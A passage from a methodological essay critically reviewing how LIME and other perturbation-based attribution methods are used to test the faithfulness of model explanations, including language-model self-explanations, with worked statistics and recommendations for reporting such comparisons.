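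A true explanation can also score badly on this check. If a model writes "I chose D because of the word 'sails', and nothing else in the question mattered", only the word "sails" in that explanation depends directly on "sails" in the question. The other words depend on the instructions, the option letters and ordinary grammar, so LIME could rank the input words very differently for the explanation than for the answer.

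Copying also complicates the scores for the answer. The model has to give both the option's letter and its text, as in "D. windy". If LIME blanks out "windy" in the list of options, the model is very unlikely to write the word, whatever led it to choose D. In an example from Admoni and colleagues, "windy" is among the high-scoring tokens for the answer, and at least part of its score probably reflects copying.

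### How much of the difference between explanations is noise

The best and worst of five scores will differ even if the variation is random, so the wide gap that Admoni and colleagues point to does not by itself show that Spearman correlation detects differences in explanation quality. For five draws from a normal distribution, the expected gap is 2.33 standard deviations. The 8-billion-parameter model's gap on ECQA was 0.267, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.115.

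The correlation between a fixed ranking of $m$ tokens and a random one has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m-1}$, which is 0.115 when $m$ is about 77. A multiple-choice question with its options and instructions is close to that length, so random scores for the explanations would produce a similar gap. LIME's scores weren't entirely random, since the average correlations are above zero, but most of the variation between explanations could be sampling error. LIME ran only once per explanation, so the data can't separate sampling error from real differences between explanations. Running it twice on the same explanation would show how much the correlation varies from sampling alone.

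For the same model and questions, cosine similarity averaged 0.077 for the worst explanation and 0.087 for the best. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest scores, so those scores probably changed little from one explanation to the next. The wider spread in Spearman correlations therefore probably came mostly from the order of tokens with small scores. Admoni and colleagues treat the wider spread as a reason to prefer Spearman, but a noisier measure would also have a wider spread. Testing whether Spearman is better at separating good explanations from bad ones, or only noisier, requires explanations already known to be good or bad.

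They also found that self-consistency hardly differed between correct and incorrect answers (0.186 and 0.182 for the 8-billion-parameter model on ECQA). We would expect this if self-consistency measured faithfulness, because a model can accurately describe its reasons for a wrong answer, but we would also expect it if the scores were noise.

### Training a model to agree with LIME

Admoni and colleagues then used the scores as a training signal. For each question, they paired the explanations with the highest and lowest Spearman correlations. They then used Direct Preference Optimization to train the model to make the higher-scoring explanation more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. They repeated this with a version of Integrated Gradients in place of LIME. If both methods measure faithfulness reasonably well, models that learned to give more faithful explanations from one method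 should also score better under the other.

The table gives mean Spearman correlations before and after training. Each model trained on questions from the dataset in its row.

| Questions and model | Trained and scored with LIME | Trained and scored with Integrated Gradients | Trained with Integrated Gradients, scored with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, 8B | 0.182 → 0.206 | 0.425 → 0.437 | 0.177 → 0.177 |
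| ECQA, 3B | 0.225 → 0.247 | 0.367 → 0.419 | 0.194 → 0.192 |
| ARC-Easy, 8B | 0.120 → 0.149 | 0.456 → 0.471 | 0.137 → 0.135 |
| ARC-Easy, 3B | 0.207 → 0.232 | 0.432 → 0.462 | 0.173 → 0.175 |

The LIME gains are small, but they are probably real because they appeared on questions held out from training. They also suggest that the training pairs contained some signal as well as noise. The gains carried over to ARC-Challenge and CODAH, where mean correlations rose by 9.5% to 14.3% when the trained model wrote both answer and explanation. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5% on the datasets used for training.

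Some of the percentages Admoni and colleagues report exaggerate the effect. They write that training nearly doubled the worst-case score on ARC-Easy, but that score went from −0.019 to 0.018, both practically zero. They also say the trends hold for a third model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, but its worst-case correlation rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087, and its median fell from 0.242 to 0.232.

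None of the gains under Integrated Gradients carried over to LIME. The clearest case is the 3-billion-parameter model on ECQA, whose correlation rose by 0.052 under Integrated Gradients but fell by 0.001 under LIME. The 8-billion-parameter model had almost no gain under Integrated Gradients to carry over. Admoni and colleagues report that models trained with LIME also failed to improve under Integrated Gradients, and that when they added KernelSHAP, improvements mostly appeared only under the method used in training. Their results table for this experiment covers only models trained with Integrated Gradients and tested with LIME.

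They conclude that each method captures a different notion of importance, and they reject the alternative that training exploited artefacts of one method. Training used only Spearman correlation, but cosine similarity also improved, by up to 92.8%. They argue that cosine similarity should have got worse if the model had learned to exploit noise in the method.

This argument doesn't work, because both measures use the same LIME scores. Suppose LIME always overrates the last word of the question. A model that learns to inflate that word's score in its explanations will raise both its Spearman correlation and its cosine similarity without becoming more faithful. The 92.8% rise is also small in absolute terms, from about 0.011 to 0.021 on a scale that goes up to 1. Improvement under a method with different errors would be good evidence against artefacts, but the researchers looked for this and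 mostly didn't find it.

Another result makes it harder to say what the training changed. When Admoni and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model only to imitate the highest-scoring explanations, its mean correlation on ECQA fell 41%, from 0.182 to 0.107. They infer that the model needs to see rejected explanations too. But imitating the best explanations should have helped at least a little if they had a recognisable quality that made them faithful.

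The researchers also compared how LIME and Integrated Gradients rank the same five explanations, using 10,880 ECQA questions. They report a Top-1 agreement of about 0.2 and a Top-3 agreement of about 0.6, and call this moderate, but they don't define either measure. If Top-1 agreement is how often both methods rank the same explanation first, random rankings would average 0.2 (1/5). If Top-3 agreement is either the share of the top three that both methods have in common or how often one method's top explanation is among the other's top three, random rankings would average 0.6 (3/5).

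On these readings, knowing which explanation LIME ranks first doesn't help predict which one Integrated Gradients ranks first. The two training sets would then contain practically unrelated preferences, so it would be unsurprising that the gains did not carry over. Chance-level agreement could mean that the two methods measure different things precisely, or that the differences they find between explanations are mostly noise. Either way, LIME ranking one of the five explanations first doesn't show that it is the most faithful.

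In the July 2026 version of *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues describe the gains as a step towards faithful alignment between decisions and explanations. The results support the narrower claim that researchers can train small models to score somewhat higher on a chosen attribution method.

### Explanations for matching database records

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' self-explanations with explanations from methods related to LIME. Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, for example whether a Nikon D850 listed by one shop is the same product as a Nikon D750 listed by another. Three language models made such decisions on ten datasets and scored how much each field or word had contributed. They also wrote counterfactual explanations,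 which are changed versions of the records that should reverse the decision.

The comparison included LEMON, which adapts LIME to pairs of records, and CERTA, which instead copies values into a record from another real record until the decision flips. CERTA scores each field by the probability that changing it is necessary for the flip. Because the values come from real records, no field is missing, though the combination of values may still be odd.

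Teofili and colleagues found the self-explanations unstable and only weakly faithful. They found the established methods significantly more trustworthy, but these need far too much computation to run routinely on language models. Huang and colleagues got a more favourable result for self-explanations with ChatGPT.

The faithfulness test may have favoured LEMON, because LEMON calculates its scores in a similar way. The test masks the features that an explanation ranks highly and measures how much the model's performance drops, while LEMON masks or replaces features and records the effect. The language models got no instructions on how to calculate their scores, and when Teofili and colleagues asked them how they had done it, the answers were largely inconsistent. It's therefore unclear whether the models' scores were estimates of the effect of masking at all.

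The evidence on instability can also be interpreted in more than one way. Teofili and colleagues varied the prompt, sometimes asking for step-by-step reasoning and sometimes giving worked examples. If a different prompt in effect creates a different model, as Huang and colleagues argue, a faithful explanation may have to change with it. The counterfactual explanations are easier to judge. For example, one more query can test an explanation that changing "D850" to "D750" would turn a non-match into a match.

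Teofili and colleagues also propose ELLMER, a hybrid method that uses self-explanations to decide which perturbations to try first. They report quality comparable to the established methods with as little as a tenth of the computation. ELLMER would be a poor choice for checking self-explanations because it starts from the claims it is supposed to check, as BayLIME does when its prior comes from the method under test.

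### Whether perturbation suits language models at all

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a July 2026 position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, argues that the usual faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Most of these tests perturb the input, as LIME does, and rely on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg described in 2020. Herrewijnen and colleagues think all three fail for language models.

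One assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Language models can also give different outputs to the same prompt, so a single run is weak evidence. This second objection is correct, but a researcher can address it fairly easily by repeating the query or, with an open model, by reading the probabilities directly, as Admoni and colleagues did.

Another assumption is that a model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so inputs that look nearly identical to people may not be similar for the model. A LIME score would correctly show that the comma mattered, but the score is hard to interpret. The comma may have mattered only in the way a typing error does, and nobody would expect a self-explanation to mention it.

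The remaining assumption is that parts of the input contribute independently. Against this, Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models often still answer when the relevant information is gone. A model may assign a sentiment to a review with all its sentiment words removed, because it falls back on general knowledge. It may also refuse to answer a mangled prompt. I find this the strongest of the objections, because LIME typically removes about half of the words, so its scores can mostly reflect how the model guesses from fragments.

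However, Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that the same observation can count against the explanation. If a model cites the word "superb" as its reason and its answer stays the same without that word, the word may never have been the reason, "wonderful" later in the review may have been enough, or the model may have guessed. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy propose removing the words that a model names, but the results are ambiguous in the same way.

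Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend judging self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still requires a test of faithfulness.

### Predicting the model's answers to related inputs

Ordinary sentences may be easier to test by what they imply about other inputs. A researcher shows a person or another model one question with the language model's answer, and asks for a prediction of its answers to related questions. Half of the predictors also see the self-explanation. The explanation's value is

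$$\Delta=\text{accuracy with the explanation}-\text{accuracy without it}$$

Herrewijnen and colleagues set this approach aside because they consider it based on faithfulness and plausibility. They do cite *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, February 2026), which reports that self-explanations help predict model behaviour.

This test can reward a self-explanation for information that LIME's scores don't contain. For example, the classifier that flags complaints containing "refund" or "broken" would flag a complaint with both words. An explanation that either word would have been enough lets a reader correctly predict the result when "refund", "broken" or both are removed. LIME gives each word a score of 0.5, but it would give the same scores for a classifier that requires both words. A reader who knows only that the classifier uses one of these two rules can predict the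 result when both words are removed, but has to guess the result when only one is removed, and so gets two of the three cases right on average. Comparing the self-explanation with LIME's scores would miss this advantage.

A false explanation can pass the prediction test if the researcher chooses the related inputs badly. Suppose a model rejects loan applicants for being young but cites their short employment history. Most young applicants also have short employment histories, so the false reason predicts the model's decisions fairly well. The researcher needs applicants who have one trait without the other, such as a 50-year-old who has just started her first job. The result also depends on who makes the predictions. A strong predictor may do so well without the explanation that even a faithful one hardly improves its predictions and therefore looks useless.

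### Length, cost, sampling and concepts

Huang and colleagues found LIME's default of 5,000 perturbations for text impractical. They used ten per token, an average of 183 per sentence, and each explanation still took about 20 minutes. At the same speed, ten perturbations per word for a 2,000-word document would take about 36 hours. Computing is faster now, but people also give language models much longer inputs. Scoring whole sentences or paragraphs instead of words would reduce the number of queries, but it would also change what the scores mean, as merging image patches does.

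Random sampling of outputs adds a second source of error. If a researcher sees only a sampled yes or no, the model is close to undecided on most perturbations, and LIME keeps or removes each word with equal probability, then a LIME score from $n$ perturbations has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$. With 183 perturbations that is 0.07, which could easily hide the effect of a single word. Models that write out their reasoning before answering make this worse, because each perturbed prompt can start a different line of reasoning.

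These costs help explain why Admoni and colleagues built the Self-Consistency Bank from only two small Llama models from 2024, and tested Qwen2.5 on a single dataset. Current leading models are far more capable, and many are available only through paid interfaces that may not return the probabilities their method needs. The correlations that Admoni and colleagues report could be higher or lower for these models.

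Many of the reasons a model gives don't correspond to particular words, and this would remain a problem even if queries took less compute. A model may explain its answer by saying that a review is sarcastic or that an applicant seems overqualified. LIME can score "brilliant" and "yawned" in a sarcastic review, but no single word stands for the sarcasm, and deleting words may remove the sarcasm without the scores showing that it was there.

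*Walk the Talk* (2025) tests explanations at the level of concepts instead. In such a test, the researcher changes a whole concept and leaves the rest of the text intact. For instance, to check whether an applicant's gender affected a decision, they would change the name, the pronouns and every other mention of gender together, then compare the model's answers. If the answers change but the model's self-explanation doesn't mention gender, the explanation has left out a factor that affected the decision. LIME could miss the effect of gender because deleting one pronoun leaves the others in place, so each may get a score close to zero. The rewritten text also reads like a normal application, so the model is less likely to be guessing from fragments. But someone has to decide which concepts to test, and changing one can accidentally change another. For example, a new first name may also suggest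 a different age.

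## Checks that do not rely on another explainer

Some tests check an attribution against the model's behaviour and need no reference explanation. Huang and colleagues ran two of these tests on ChatGPT's word scores. In one they removed the top-ranked words, and in the other they kept only those words.

### Removing the top features, or keeping only those

Let $T$ be the set of top-ranked features. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing $T$, and sufficiency is the fall after removing everything except $T$:

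$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus T),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(T)$$

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count in an attribution's favour. The picture model from earlier outputs 0.9 if all five patches of a shape are visible, plus 0.1 if a sixth patch is visible. LIME's limit scores with a wide kernel rank the sixth patch first, while leave-one-out scores rank the five shape patches first.

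| Fall in output | LIME's ranking | Leave-one-out ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top patch removed (bigger is better) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Only top patch kept (smaller is better) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Top five patches removed (bigger is better) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Only top five patches kept (smaller is better) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each ranking does better on two of the four tests, even though the model is fully known and neither set of scores contains noise. Averaging over several sizes of $T$ makes the result depend less on any one size, but someone still has to pick the sizes.

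### Why these tests are not neutral

When $T$ contains one feature, comprehensiveness is that feature's leave-one-out score, so no method can do better than ranking by leave-one-out scores. Sufficiency with one feature depends on what that feature does when all the others are missing. LIME gives little weight to a feature's effect when the others are all present or all missing. With six features, coin-flip sampling and a wide kernel, each of these cases gets 1/32 of the weight in a LIME score, compared with 1/6 in a Shapley value. A test that removes or keeps one feature therefore tends to favour Shapley values over LIME. A test that removes half the features should help LIME, because it runs the model on the kind of input that LIME uses to fit its surrogate.

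In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument about tests that score an attribution by how well it predicts the model's outputs on synthetic inputs near the original. Fitting a linear model to those same inputs gives the best possible score, so the choice of inputs in effect determines which method wins. If the test uses squared error and random noise, the best attribution is a version of LIME. As the noise shrinks, it becomes the gradient, and with a suitable weighting of inputs whose features take average values, it becomes SHAP.

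They apply this argument to the prediction gap, a test that adds noise to the top features and averages the absolute change in output. They call it interchangeable with LIME apart from the type of error. That claim is too strong, because the prediction gap depends only on which features are at the top, not on the sizes of their scores. With one feature, it is closer to a leave-one-out score than to LIME. But the test and LIME rely on the same kind of unnatural input, so both can give misleading results if a model behaves strangely on such inputs.

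Results on scanned documents only partly fit this concern. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight datasets and four models, using the same feature groups and reference values for the tests as for the explanations. As expected, two methods that hide parts of the input one at a time were among the four most faithful, but so were raw attention weights, which involve no removal. LIME ranked outside the top four, though sampling noise may have lowered its rank because it had only 200 perturbations for inputs that can contain 512 pieces of text as well as image patches.

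Saifullah and colleagues also propose a way to choose the reference value. They replace 10% to 80% of the features, chosen at random, with each candidate value and keep the candidate that reduces the model's accuracy least. They reason that all candidates remove information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from the input being unlike the training data. But a candidate can also reduce accuracy very little because it fails to remove the information, as when blue replaces a patch of blue sky.

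### Deleting words and masking them

Some small language models return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text, which makes them fast enough to explain with hundreds of perturbations. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compared explanations of one such model with 0.8 billion parameters. The model had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other in 100 sentence pairs, and how urgently a patient needed care in computer-generated emergency-room notes. The table gives comprehensiveness for questions with three options, averaged over removing between 1% and 50% of the words.

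| Input and removal | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, words deleted | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.195 |
| Sentence pairs, words masked | 0.526 | 0.577 | 0.584 | 0.297 |
| Emergency notes, words deleted | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.056 |
| Emergency notes, words masked | 0.385 | 0.406 | 0.426 | 0.111 |

LIME scores slightly higher than KernelSHAP when Delaunay deletes words, and slightly lower when he replaces them with a mask marker. Switching from deletion to masking raises the random ranking's score by half on the sentence pairs and doubles it on the notes, although randomly chosen words can't have become more important. The marker itself probably disturbs the model, in which case some of the fall in output isn't due to losing the words it replaced.

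Delaunay also planted rules in the prompt, such as one to call a case urgent if the note contains "velvet" or "cobalt". He tested four models and counted only the cases in which they followed the rule. "Found" is the share of planted words that appear among the top k ranked words, where k is the number of planted words.

| Rule | Leave-one-out: found | LIME: found | KernelSHAP: found | Leave-one-out: compr. | LIME: compr. | KernelSHAP: compr. |
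|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.731 |
| Either of two words | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.464 | 0.620 | 0.722 |
| Any of three words | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 0.444 | 0.440 | 0.618 |
| Both of two words | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.685 | 0.684 | 0.684 |

This comparison is good evidence for removal tests in simple cases, because comprehensiveness was clearly lower where a method missed planted words. It also shows that LIME can do worse than leave-one-out on a rule with redundant words. With unlimited perturbations and a wide kernel, LIME would score each of the three words 0.25 and every other word 0, so it should have found them all. With a kernel narrow enough to keep 90% of the words, the 0.25 would fall to 0.01, and a little noise from a limited sample can hide a score that small. The comparison doesn't show whether kernel width or sample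 size caused LIME to miss words.

The two tests ranked the methods differently on the emergency notes. Leave-one-out had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, but 55% of its top words came from the sentences that determined the correct urgency, compared with 50% for LIME and 48% for KernelSHAP. Those sentences are only a rough guide to what the model used, because although Delaunay counted only notes that the model had classified correctly, a model can be right for other reasons.

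LIME's sampling noise was considerable. On ten inputs, again for the three-option questions, its rankings from 512 perturbations had an average correlation of 0.79 with its rankings from 1,024. If the two samples were independent, even an explanation that exactly matched the scores LIME would converge to with unlimited perturbations would have a correlation of only about 0.86 with a 512-perturbation run.

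### An audit without a random baseline

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, tested explanations of models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features. They replaced the top features with their average values and calculated

$$F_k=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x\setminus T_k)|}{|f(x)|}$$

where $T_k$ contains the top $k$ features. For LIME on XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, the average was 0.622 after replacing three features and 0.620 after replacing 82. The output therefore changed by about 38% in both cases. Ralinirina and colleagues conclude that the model was so confident that the test could no longer tell good explanations from bad ones.

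The same numbers could mean that LIME did very well. If the model relies on only three features and LIME finds them, replacing the other 79 should make no further difference. The audit doesn't include a random ranking, which would have settled the question. If replacing three random features also changed the output by 38%, the test would be uninformative. If it changed the output by almost nothing, LIME would have found the features that matter.

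The direction of the score is also a problem. Ralinirina and colleagues treat a high $F_k$ as a sign that the top features matter, but by their formula a high $F_k$ means that replacing those features hardly changed the output. An attribution that put ten irrelevant features first would get a perfect $F_{10}$. On a neural network, replacing LIME's top ten features changed the output by about 4%, while replacing SHAP's top ten changed it by about 27%. SHAP had apparently found more influential features, yet LIME got the higher overall Trust Score in the audit (0.812 versus 0.729).

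### Tests on sets of equally accurate models

Metamorphic testing is a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output nobody knows. The tester changes the input and checks whether the output changes as it should. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) applied this technique to LIME and SHAP in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. A Rashomon set is a group of models that are about equally accurate but may work differently. The researchers built one for each dataset by training 85 models and keeping those whose error was within 15% of the best model's. This left 16 models for California house prices and 27 for wine quality.

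One test shifts each feature by the same amount and records how far the prediction moves. If the attribution is faithful, features with larger scores should move the prediction further. The table shows the results of this test and three others, averaged over the models and 50 test inputs.

| Test | Houses: LIME | Houses: SHAP | Wine: LIME | Wine: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between scores and movements (higher is better) | 0.711 | 0.626 | 0.313 | 0.290 |
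| Top feature fails to move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 20% | 26% |
| Low-scored features that still affect the prediction or explanation | 30% | 33% | 26% | 28% |
| Ratio of the top two scores doesn't match the ratio of movements | 33% | 51% | 69% | 70% |

Random scores would have a rank correlation of about 0, so both methods' scores contain real information. LIME's small lead may come from the test itself, because shifting a feature measures something close to a slope. That favours LIME over SHAP, as OpenXAI's comparison with regression coefficients did. The test may also cause some of the errors, because every model that qualified on the housing data combines many decision trees, whose predictions move in steps, and Spieker and colleagues did not systematically vary the size of the shift. Even so, a correlation of 0.31 on the wine data is too low to treat LIME's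 full ranking as ground truth for how sensitive these models are to each feature.

They also compared explanations between models. LIME's top feature differed between two housing models in only 3% of comparisons and between two wine models in fewer than 1%, while SHAP's differed in 10% and 12%. Perhaps one feature really dominated in all these models. When SHAP's top features differed, the models' sensitivities usually didn't support the difference, so SHAP's greater variety doesn't show that it is more accurate. But LIME may also have missed real differences between models. If so, an explanation that always ranked the dataset's most important feature first, without using the model at all, would agree with LIME's top feature almost every time.

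### Predicting the output from real data

Rawal and colleagues set out three principles for a test that avoids both unnatural inputs and reference explanations. The test must not prefer the same explanation for every input (local contextualization) or for every model (model relativism). Its result for a realistic input must not depend on how the model treats unrealistic ones (on-manifold evaluation).

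Their own test, AXE, applies to tabular data and models with two possible outputs. It works as follows:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest scores, ignoring their signs.
2. Drop all other columns from the dataset.
3. Find the $k$ rows closest to the explained input in the remaining columns.
4. Predict the model's output for that input from its outputs for those $k$ rows.
5. Repeat this for every input, using each explanation's own top features, and report how often the prediction is right.

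Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive and does not use $x_2$, and the data form four equal clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For an input at (2, 2), if an explanation names $x_1$, the neighbours all have positive $x_1$ and output 1, so AXE is close to 1. If it names $x_2$ instead, the neighbours come from both upper clusters and half of them have output 0, so AXE is about 0.5.

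Rawal and colleagues also scored four explanations of one diabetes prediction, using four features and five neighbours. Plain gradients got 0.4, LIME 0.6, Integrated Gradients 0.8 and SHAP 1.0. The scores for LIME and SHAP differ by only two of the five neighbouring patients, which is weak evidence about the methods in general.

A stronger test used models built to mislead LIME or SHAP. These models base their predictions on race or sex for realistic data but behave differently on perturbed inputs, so LIME or SHAP reports a harmless decoy feature instead. In all ten set-ups, AXE gave a higher score to explanations that named the protected feature than to those that named a decoy. The prediction gap on important features failed to do this in three set-ups, and the prediction gap on unimportant features failed in seven. A comparison with LIME would have failed whenever LIME reported the decoy,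 because the false explanation would have matched LIME's.

### The case against an ideal explanation

Rawal and colleagues object to judging explanations against a fixed ideal, such as the coefficients of a linear model, because the ideal is the same for every input while the explanations are supposed to be local. Many agreement measures also compare only the order and sign of feature importances. These measures would give any explanation the same score against a model with coefficients (0.99, 0.01) as against one with (0.99, 0.98), although the second feature hardly matters in one model and matters almost as much as the first feature in the other. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, add that a fixed ideal encourages explanation methods that hide differences between equally accurate models.

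The point about order and sign is an argument against those measures. Cosine similarity, for example, would distinguish the two models. The objection to a fixed ideal is also weaker against LIME, because LIME computes its scores separately for each input and model. LIME breaks the third principle, since its scores depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs.

The strongest objection to AXE is that a feature can predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a model predicts whether students pass by adding up ten exam marks, and the dataset also has a column for overall grade, which the model ignores. The grade predicts the model's output better than any single mark, so with $n=1$, AXE would give a higher score to an explanation that ranks the grade first. The only way to test whether the model uses the grade is to change it and nothing else, but the third principle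 rules out this test because the resulting input is unrealistic.

Rawal and colleagues' own results show that unused features can score well. On data about crime in US communities, explanations that included neither the protected feature nor a decoy scored 0.78 to 0.79, although the models used only the protected feature. Correlated columns could explain this. So could uneven outputs, because if a model gives the same answer for 80% of rows, even neighbours chosen by irrelevant features will often predict it correctly. AXE is therefore a reasonable test of whether an explanation helps people predict a model on realistic data, but a high score doesn't show that the model used the features in the explanation.

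### What a comparison with LIME should report

Researchers may still want to compare explanations with LIME, for instance when a company gives access to a model's outputs but not its gradients. They should report the following:

- The agreement score over repeated LIME seeds, with an interval. Sampling noise lowers the score of even a perfect explanation.
- The local fit for each prediction. When it is poor, LIME's coefficients are a bad summary of the model's outputs, even on LIME's own perturbations.
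- The result over a range of kernel widths and reference values chosen in advance. Changing either can reorder the features without any change in the model.
- The score of random explanations on the same measure. Without it, readers can't tell whether 0.7 is high or what almost any list would get.
- Agreement with a second method that makes different assumptions, such as Integrated Gradients. KernelSHAP can repeat LIME's mistakes because it also removes features and fits a regression.
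- The score of a correct explanation on a similar model whose use of features is known. This shows how far below perfect agreement a faithful explanation can fall.

The running time depends heavily on the model. Testing every combination of ten seeds, five kernel widths and three reference values takes 150 LIME runs per prediction. Based on Delaunay's timings for 512 perturbations, those runs would take three to eight minutes on a fast decision model and between 10 and 100 hours on a model that writes out its answer.
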